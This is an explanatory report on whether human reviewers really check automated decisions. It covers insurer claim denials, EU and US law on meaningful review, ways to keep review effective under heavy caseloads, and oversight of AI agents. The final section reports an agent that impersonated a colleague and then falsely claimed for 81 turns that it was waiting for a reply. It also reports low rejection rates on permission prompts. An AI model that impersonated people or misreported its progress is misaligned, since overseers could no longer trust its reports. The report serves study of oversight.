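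Parikh and Lexa also point out that disagreeing with AI can create work. Some radiologists now add a sentence to their report explaining why they rejected an AI's false alarm, partly because people may blame them more for missing an abnormality that the AI had detected. This gives a radiologist with many scans to read a reason to accept the AI's mark even when it looks wrong.

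## Sign-off in seconds, and what the law counts as real review

According to reporters who obtained internal documents from one large American health insurer, its doctors signed denials without opening the patient's file, which is less review than a radiologist gives a scan in 16 seconds. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have been trying to write rules that distinguish a real review from a mere signature, which is hard because both can leave the same record.

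### How Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described PxDx, software the insurer Cigna used to process claims, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The name is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". When a clinic or laboratory sent a bill, PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on the list of those for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. If it was, Cigna paid automatically. If it wasn't, the claim joined a batch that a Cigna doctor could deny all at once.

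Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former Cigna employees told reporters that the company's doctors signed off on denials in batches without looking at medical records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

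That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 70 doctors for the two months. At that average, doctors could have reviewed only a small share of the claims carefully. Even if they had spent no time on the rest, 100 hours would have been enough for five-minute reviews of only 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total.

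Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, that it only matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence, and that it does not deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. The last point is true, but the patient may still get the bill, which was $350 for a vitamin D test in the investigation's opening case.

Many mismatches arguably don't need a doctor. If a clinic typed the wrong code, reading the patient's history adds nothing, and the clinic can correct the bill. But a mismatch can also mean that the patient has an unusual reason for the test, and somebody has to open the file to find that out. The 1.2 seconds is good evidence that doctors weren't checking for such reasons, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

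Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Health plans in the case included a promise that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the patients argued that Cigna broke it by leaving the decision to software. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. He did not decide whether Cigna had acted unlawfully.

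### The 90% figure comes from a different case

The claim that about 90% of denials were overturned on appeal comes from a lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, over different software, but accounts of the Cigna case often apply it to the denials there. Pan does this in *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* without naming the insurer, and concludes that the system had a "near-systematic error rate".

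That software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict is a guide to planning care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue.

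The families' complaint alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and treated this as the software's error rate. It also said that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Taken together, the two figures say very little about denials in general. If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the unknown share of wrong denials among those nobody appealed, the error rate for all denials is

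E = ar + (1 − a)u

If 2,000 out of a million denials are appealed and 1,800 are overturned, nobody has looked again at the other 998,000. Assuming every appeal reached the right answer, the error rate for all million denials is 0.18% if those 998,000 were all right and 99.98% if they were all wrong.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower than 90%, though some are too ill to appeal. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor has sent new documents, so the first decision may have been reasonable given the original file. Patients don't appeal wrong approvals, so appeals can't reveal those errors.

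An audit of randomly chosen denials avoids most of these problems. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2018 that private Medicare insurers had reversed 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed, and that only about 1% of denials were appealed. For a 2022 report, the inspector general's reviewers examined a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019. They found that 13% of the refused requests for advance authorisation had met Medicare's coverage rules. That error rate is bad for patients who need the care, but it is far lower than the 75% reversed on appeal. The two reports cover different years and somewhat different denials, but the gap suggests how misleading appeals can be.

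### Europe's test of who really decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

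The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since an organisation could have an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines finalised in 2018, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Signing a batch of unread claims wouldn't meet that standard.

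The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

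The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender would owe one but wouldn't know how the score was made.

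This test depends on what usually happens, even if the employee has the formal power to say no. But the court set no threshold for "strongly", and frequent agreement is ambiguous evidence. Judges in Dane County agreed with 76% of the bail recommendations they saw, but their decisions would have matched about 70% without seeing them. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a poor score may be copying the score, or its staff may have found the same unpaid debts themselves. Finding out which would require comparing these decisions with ones made without the score, and few lenders have any reason to do that.

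Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

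These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. "Support" could be read to include enough staff, but a company could also read it to mean a help desk. The Act probably wouldn't cover a system like PxDx. Its high-risk list includes the pricing of health insurance but not private insurers' claims decisions, and software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside its definition of AI. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies to automated processing of any kind.

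### American rules that require a clinician

US health insurance rules more often specify who must decide. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's insurance for older people, a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. Federal guidance from February 2024 allows insurers to use algorithms to help make decisions, as long as they base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. An insurer can't end a patient's nursing home stay based only on an algorithm's estimate of how long similar patients stayed.

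California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars an AI tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the relevant field must decide. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, also regulates how the clinician reviews a denial. A medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

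The Arizona wording matters because licensed doctors were already signing Cigna's denials. If a rule requires only a qualified person's decision, a doctor can formally comply in 1.2 seconds, but signing a batch is hard to reconcile with "individually review". An insurer could still give its doctors one file at a time and 20 seconds for each, and the regulator would have to argue about what counts as independent judgement. State insurance laws also generally don't cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims.

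### Colorado puts the burden of proof on the deployer

Colorado has gone further than other states in specifying what counts as evidence of a real review. Its law on automated decision-making technology covers hiring, lending, housing, education, health care, insurance and public services. The law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The attorney general had to explain how to determine whether a tool meets that test.

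The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two standards for deciding which AI outputs the law covers. Under the first, an output fell outside the law only if its effect was trifling or incidental. Under the second, it could also fall outside if other information played a significantly larger role. Suppose a hiring manager gives an AI score one-fifth of the weight and interviews four-fifths. The tool would be covered under the first standard but might not be under the second. The October draft adopted the second, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce.

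Under both standards, the law would presume that a score or recommendation about a person had influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it and the decision was consistent with it. The *deployer*, meaning the organisation using the tool, could rebut this presumption with evidence.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text, under which a score is presumed to influence a decision if the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Evidence against the presumption can include an independent review of substantial other information, the reviewer's authority and expertise, and proof that the reviewer "had the time reasonably necessary". Neither of the August standards mentioned time. Because the adopted rules do, an employer's staffing and caseload can now become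 evidence about whether its reviews are real.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager who studies work samples, interviews the candidates and also sees their AI scores is still presumed to have been influenced by the scores, but can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

Crenshaw objected in October that Colorado's presumption of influence "conflates correlation with causation". It would apply even to a reviewer who reached the tool's conclusion independently, which Crenshaw thinks removes the incentive to review at all. Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. If Colorado's October test had applied to the Dane County judges, it would have presumed influence whenever they agreed with a recommendation they saw, although they would have agreed with most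 of those recommendations anyway. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the deployer knows how many cases its reviewers had and what they opened, which a rejected applicant has no way to find out.

Colorado's first August standard would have let a deployer show that the reviewer recorded a judgement before seeing the output. That is persuasive only if the final decision matches the first judgement, because people in the heart-sound study who had to answer first often gave up a correct answer once they saw the AI's. The adopted rules also accept as evidence a decision that departs from the output. This makes sense for a single applicant, since a score that recommended hiring someone is unlikely to explain their rejection. It is a weak sign of careful review in general, because a reviewer can disagree often and still catch few errors.

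"Reasonably necessary" is vaguer than a fixed minimum review time, but a minimum would probably work worse. Sixteen seconds may be enough for an easy mammogram, while ten minutes may be too little for a disputed disability claim. Under the standard, deployers have to justify their own figure, and many will struggle to do so. Staney writes that recruiting teams tracked how fast recruiters made decisions but never how they made them.

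If a deployer can't rebut the presumption, its tool is covered, which isn't a violation but brings duties to the people the tool affects. The deployer must give anyone who gets an adverse decision an explanation within 30 days. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft, would require the explanation to describe the tool's role and that of any human reviewer. A landlord might have to tell a tenant, for example, that software scored applicants to set their deposits and that an employee reviewed the scores. Under the adopted rules, as Staney describes them, a person who asks for human review must get it within 45 days, and AI "may not assist".

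A busy deployer may find it easiest to accept that the law covers its tool, let reviewers work as quickly as before, and do a proper review only when someone asks. That would concentrate scarce time on people with a reason to complain, which is sensible up to a point. But as with appeals, people who don't ask would get no proper review, and the deployer would learn little about errors in their cases.

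California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only if a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The two states look for similar things in a reviewer, but Colorado presumes that a visible score mattered to the decision.

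It is unclear when Colorado's rules will have any force. Staney reports that they are adopted but not yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that deployers get 60 days to fix a violation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is also challenging the law. In April, the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) issued an order that applies to the earlier version of the law and any replacement. It covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), these violations are protected from penalties and investigation, so a deployer that ignores the rules in early January may never be held accountable.

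### Does requiring a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and rarely improve on the algorithm. Requiring human oversight then gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a tool that is too inaccurate or unfair to use alone, point to the employee who approves each decision, and blame that employee when something goes wrong.

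Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system. If reviewers can't catch the errors that matter, the agency shouldn't use the tool for that decision, with or without human review.

His first premise is a little too strong. In the London breast screening study, the pairs of readers who settled disagreements were usually right when they overruled the AI, and about one in ten bail judges did better than the algorithm. But those results depended on the people and the setting, which supports his demand for evidence before adoption. Most of the laws described here assume that a reviewer with the right training and authority will be effective, and none of them requires the deployer to measure how effective the reviewer is.

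The main reply to Green is that a reviewer does more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list other reasons to involve a person, such as justifying the decision, respecting the dignity of the people affected, and providing accountability. An insurer that removes the doctor also removes the person who must answer for the denial. The Cigna lawsuit gives this some support. Because their health plans promised that a medical director would decide, the patients could argue that none really had. If the plans had said that software would match codes against a list, the patients would have lost that argument, no matter how bad the list was.

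But a person can be held responsible without having had any control. Elish (2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. A doctor with 1.2 seconds for each claim can be named in a complaint but can't explain why a particular patient didn't need a test. The law could make the insurer liable for wrong denials whether or not a doctor signed them, so accountability alone doesn't require a signature. Accountability is a much more convincing reason to require one when the reviewer has read the file and can explain the decision.

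Colorado's rules partly match Green's proposal by requiring the organisation to produce evidence, but only after the decision and only about the conditions of the review. An employer could give its recruiters enough time, other information and full authority, and document all of it, and the recruiters could still miss most of the tool's mistakes.

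## Ways to keep review working when cases outnumber reviewers

An employer that wants its recruiters to catch an AI tool's mistakes can choose which recommendations they read, measure how many errors they find, or change how they decide each case. Nearly all of these methods take recruiters' time. Under a heavy caseload, a method is worth using only if it achieves more than ordinary checking would in the same time.

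### Choosing which cases people see

An organisation with too many cases can let most recommendations take effect unread and send people only those where review is likely to pay off. A simple rule is to review a case when

P(error) × harm avoided × P(catch) > cost of review

P(error) is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and P(catch) is the chance that the reviewer notices if it is.

Suppose correcting a wrong decision avoids £1,000 of harm, a reviewer catches 70% of errors, and each review costs £20 of the reviewer's time. Review is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20/700, or 2.9%. If a long queue doubles the value of the reviewer's time and rushing halves the share of errors caught, the threshold rises to 40/350, or 11.4%. A case with a 10% chance of error would then no longer be worth reviewing.

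Reviewers also make mistakes, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) accounts for them in its version of the rule. If the reviewer in this example overrides 2% of correct recommendations, at a cost of £1,000 each, the quiet-day threshold rises from 2.9% to 5.6%. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets the cost of consulting an expert vary with how busy the experts are. A fixed threshold would send reviewers too many cases when they are busiest.

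How much harm a review can prevent depends partly on how easily the error can be corrected. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, simulated a review queue with room for 144 of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. Ranking answers by the chance of error alone put about 142 wrong answers in the queue, but the available evidence gave a clear correction for only about 43 of them. When the ranking also took account of severity and how easy an error was to fix, the queue included about 102 wrong answers with a clear correction.

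Despite the gain, the new ranking favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, and left every answer that overstated a claim unreviewed. When errors were weighted by severity, more error remained than before. The study had no human participants, and Park and colleagues set the scores for severity and ease of correction themselves, so the result supports the logic of the rule more than any particular version of it.

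The rule fails when the software badly underestimates its chance of error. If it estimates the chance at 0.1% and the true chance is 20%, a review seems to be worth 70p but is worth £140, so nobody will read the case, however skilled the reviewers are. A second AI model might flag some of these cases. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on psychology papers, found that different models caught surprisingly different errors, but even several models together could all miss the same error.

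Sorting worked well in the Swedish mammography trial and also looks promising for cervical screening. In *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists*, software classified nearly 70% of slides as negative. Cytologists, who examine cells for signs of disease, still read these 29,625 slides and found mild or uncertain abnormalities on about 510 of them (1.72%). If the laboratory had stopped reading these slides, it could have learned of the abnormalities only by checking a sample.

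### Auditing a random sample

Suppose an agency lets 50,000 recommendations a month take effect unread, then examines 500 of them at random and finds ten errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 1% and 3.7%. At ten minutes a case, the audit takes 83 hours. It corrects only ten of roughly 1,000 errors, so it is useful mainly for estimating how many there are.

Audits suit heavy caseloads because their precision depends on sample size and hardly at all on the number of cases. An agency with 500,000 recommendations could learn about as much from a random sample of 500 as an agency with far fewer could. The sample also includes cases the system was confident about, which sorting by confidence leaves out.

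An audit can still miss errors, however, if the auditors overlook them too. Most US laboratories measure their accuracy in cervical screening by re-reading slides that the first reader called negative. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, most report catching well over 95% of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. Re-reading caught only 30% of missed abnormalities when the mildest kind was included, and none of the more serious ones.

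Re-reading can make a laboratory's detection rate look higher than it is. If the first reader catches 80 of 100 abnormal slides and the re-reading finds six of the other 20, the laboratory knows of 86 and calculates a detection rate of 93% instead of the true 80%. If the re-reading finds none, the rate appears to be 100%. Laboratories in Canada and the UK have instead done a quick reading before the full one. The laboratory can then use the abnormal slides found in the full reading to measure how many the quick reading misses, and correct for that.

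Audits could also test whether review reduces defects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in random samples of AI-generated work, recording how severe each defect was, how long it took to find and whether a person had reviewed the work. Similar defect rates in reviewed and unreviewed work would be a warning sign but wouldn't prove that review was poor, because people probably review the riskiest work most.

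### Planting known errors

Planted errors, or *seeded cases*, let an organisation test reviewers without relying on a fallible auditor, because it already knows the right answers. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points. With 400 planted errors, the margin falls to about five points. If a busy month and a quiet month each have 100 planted errors, the difference between their detection rates has a margin of about 14 points, so a moderate decline under load could go unnoticed.

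Testing reviewers with planted errors takes little of their time. One planted error per 100 cases adds 1% to the caseload, though at that rate a team needs 10,000 cases to collect 100 results. If a reviewer accepts a planted error, the organisation must also be able to cancel it before it affects anyone.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that seeded cases measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error the organisation plants. They also recommend counting needless overrides on clean cases. They estimate that testing a reviewer on 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases measures sensitivity (d′) with a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to tell a good reviewer from a poor one but not to detect a slight decline in skill.

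Airports have the most experience with this method. Software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into scans of real passengers' bags, and screeners learn straight away whether they caught them. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who score below a minimum, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. After adjustment for the sampling, about 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only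 8% of images of bags. Screeners may catch some inserted threats because they look fake, so the 88% may overstate the share of real weapons they would find.

Planting realistic errors in written work is also difficult. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* inserted 100 errors, ten per paper, using a list of 62 types. The first versions were too easy for AI reviewers to catch. Making subtler errors required deleting text, so that a careful reviewer would notice that something important was missing.

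Planting errors modelled on human mistakes may also be the wrong way to test people who review AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI mistakes often won't resemble human ones, and that training AI on human approval can make its work look right to reviewers. Mistakes found in earlier audits would be better ones to plant, but they leave out errors nobody has caught.

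Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that even realistic seeded cases can overstate reviewers' usual performance if reviewers suspect a test and try harder. They cite another precedent in clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work at the leading AI companies.

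### Judging first, and waiting

*Cognitive forcing functions* are designs that make people think before they accept advice. In the best-known study of them, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some workers had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

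When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The three forcing designs raised this to 27%, and did not differ significantly from each other. People without AI were right 49% of the time, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), so people must have benefited less from the AI's right suggestions. People also tended to dislike the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions.

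Later results have been less encouraging. Judging first didn't protect participants in the heart-sound study. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs also failed to reduce bias among 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they formed their own first, but the difference was not significant. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it closely was a good strategy.

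*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) shows one way that judging before seeing the AI's answer can fail. In the third experiment, 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, people could see the AI's answer from the start, and in another, they answered first and saw it only if it differed from theirs. Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions.

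| When people saw the AI's answer | AI errors caught | Right AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 72% | 6.0% |
| Only after disagreeing with it | 62% | 4.3% |

In a study by Kokje and colleagues, people who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 84% of cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them. But in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, people's first answer was wrong in the same way, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. Both figures are calculated from the shares the study reports. A review team that investigates only disagreements would also miss these shared errors, especially where people and machines find the same cases hard.

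Forcing people to answer first may also affect what they do afterwards. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people write customer-support answers with an AI that sometimes made things up. Forcing designs did not significantly reduce the harm from what it made up. People who had to write their own answer first in some tasks used more of the AI's text in the other tasks, perhaps to make up for the earlier effort. Some people added the AI's text to an answer that was already right, even when the two conflicted.

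The added time is a more serious objection when caseloads are heavy. If reaching an independent decision and comparing it with the AI's each take as long as an ordinary review, a reviewer can handle only half as many cases. The actual increase may be smaller. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, people under time pressure took 55 seconds when they answered on their own first, instead of 41. A 30-second wait per case would still add five hours to a day with 600 cases, and it helps only if reviewers spend the time studying the case.

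*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes one experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. A busy team could require reviewers to make their own judgement before seeing the recommendation on a random tenth of cases. This would limit the extra work and show how often seeing the recommendation changes reviewers' minds, but it wouldn't improve review of the other nine-tenths.

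### Explanations, warnings and screen design

An explanation can speed up review if it lets the reviewer check the AI's reasoning without redoing the work. *AI Watchdog* cites research covering five studies and 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking was easier than solving the task. A link to the exact invoice line where the AI found a number meets that condition, but a list of factors behind a risk score usually doesn't, because the reviewer still has to assess the person.

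Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 health professionals whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Charts showing which factors had influenced the software's score did not significantly change how well participants thought they understood it or how much they trusted it. The study found signs that the charts reduced automation bias for some participants and made others rely too heavily on the software. The software was wrong in only two cases, one with the charts and one without, which is too few to show which effect is larger.

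Another option is to show reviewers the evidence without a recommendation. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, recommendations led people to say that a theme was present on less evidence, although accuracy stayed the same. One group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and the amount of evidence it needed did not differ significantly from what people without AI needed. When recommendations came with similar tools, people still needed less evidence.

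The design without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for a plain recommendation. At that pace, a team with fixed hours would review 40% fewer cases, with no measured gain in accuracy. The slower design could still be worthwhile if a lower threshold leads to the more harmful kind of mistake, such as a false accusation, but not if the extra time meant that nobody read the remaining cases.

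One inexpensive option is to warn reviewers that the system can make errors. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants used a dashboard that recommended job applicants. Those told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. Kupfer and colleagues therefore advise employers to warn reviewers about errors and to show them less condensed data. The experiment can't show whether a warning still works after months of use.

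Screens could also help reviewers decide what to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The study examined how people experienced the task, so it remains unknown whether the preferred methods catch more errors.

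### Caps, practice and equal effort

A caseload cap directly protects the time reviewers have for each case. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, US rules limit cytology staff to 100 slides in eight hours and 12.5 an hour. At that limit, each slide gets an average of 4.8 minutes. Laboratories generally allow higher numbers when a computer has already screened the slides, because staff then examine a smaller area of each one. The cap does not ensure accuracy, and the studies that found 80% detection in cervical screening did not compare laboratories with and without a cap.

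A cap also leaves the excess cases without a reviewer. The eight-person team described earlier has a total of 2,880 minutes a day for 2,880 cases, so at 4.8 minutes each it could review only 600. The organisation must hire more people, let the queue grow or let 79% of the cases through unread. If it lets cases through unread, it could use 540 reviews for the cases that the sorting rule ranks highest and 60 for a random audit of the rest.

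A minimum time per case helps less than a cap on caseloads, because a reviewer can let the time pass while doing something else. In Johnson's experiment, people with more at stake spent longer on each case but still made more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

Rotating reviewers could help if they get worse as they work through their cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes that assumption and proposes software that divides cases between people and AI, limiting how many go to people. The bail studies offer little evidence of a strong fatigue effect, so the benefit may depend on the type of work.

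There is a better case for rotating reviewers through work without AI to maintain their skills. Gan and Gan cite a study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. Regulators in some fields already require practice. In the US, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Such practice takes time away from reviewing cases, so organisations are most likely to cut it when caseloads rise.

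Finally, an organisation can make approval take as much effort as rejection, for example by requiring one piece of supporting evidence for either decision. Beck and colleagues found that extra typing made people correct an AI less often, but they did not test making approval harder. Twenty seconds of extra work per approval would add more than three hours to a day with 600 approvals. If reviewers can choose a stock reason, as doctors do when they override alerts, they may soon click one out of habit. Removing the extra work from rejection may be better.

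### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they work. For audits and planted errors, this mainly means evidence that they measure how well reviewers check AI recommendations.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Tested under a real caseload? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | Large randomised trial in breast screening | Yes |
| Planted errors | Routine use in airport security, with some unrealistic images | Yes, as a measure of detection |
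| Random audits | Sound statistics, but auditors can miss errors too | Yes, as a measure of error rates |
| Equal effort | One large experiment on the opposite change | No |
| Judging first or waiting | Several experiments with conflicting results | No |
| Explanations and warnings | Mixed results for explanations, one promising experiment on warnings | No |
| Caps, minimum times and rotation | Legal limits and practice rules, without a controlled comparison | In use, but effect on error detection untested |

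Swaroop and colleagues came closest to testing a remedy under a heavy workload, but they used only puzzles in a 20-minute session. A hospital or insurer could run a more useful test by planting the same kinds of error on busy and quiet days and randomly assigning reviewers to different remedies.

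## Reviewing the work of capable AI agents

One person can judge a scan, a bag or a risk score in a single sitting. An *AI agent* works through a task in many steps, choosing which files to edit, which programs to run and which messages to send. Its reviewer may have to approve steps while the agent works, or judge a finished program or proof that took hundreds of steps to produce.

### Ten thousand actions a day

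Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 333 hours a day, or about 56 reviewers who each read for six hours. Checking a random 5% sample would take about three reviewers, but if 1% of actions are wrong, the sample would include only about five of the 100 errors.

Reviewers can also miss errors in the work they check. On Lijo's search curve, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, a reviewer who checks for two minutes has a 33% chance of finding it. The 56 reviewers would then catch 33 of the 100 errors, and the three reviewers would catch one or two.

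An agent's actions also depend on each other. If the 10,000 actions make up 100 tasks of 100 steps each, and errors occur at random, about 63% of tasks will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^100). A reviewer who sees scattered steps from many tasks may miss these errors, because a step can look harmless out of context.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who checked only one of those reports would have had little reason to object.

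Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's AI model Claude to trace where 95 failed runs by teams of agents first went wrong. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. A typical error would therefore surface about 85% of the way through, after the agents had built a lot of work on it. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it.

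A person who read the record early might have noticed that evidence. But the study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often similar warning signs appear in successful runs. A reviewer would have to investigate those signs too.

### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of prompts asking for permission to run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show that people had stopped reading the prompts, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, so the same people can be much more demanding when they judge the direction of a whole task. But they may have rejected some of those plans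 because they changed their minds, not because they caught errors.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

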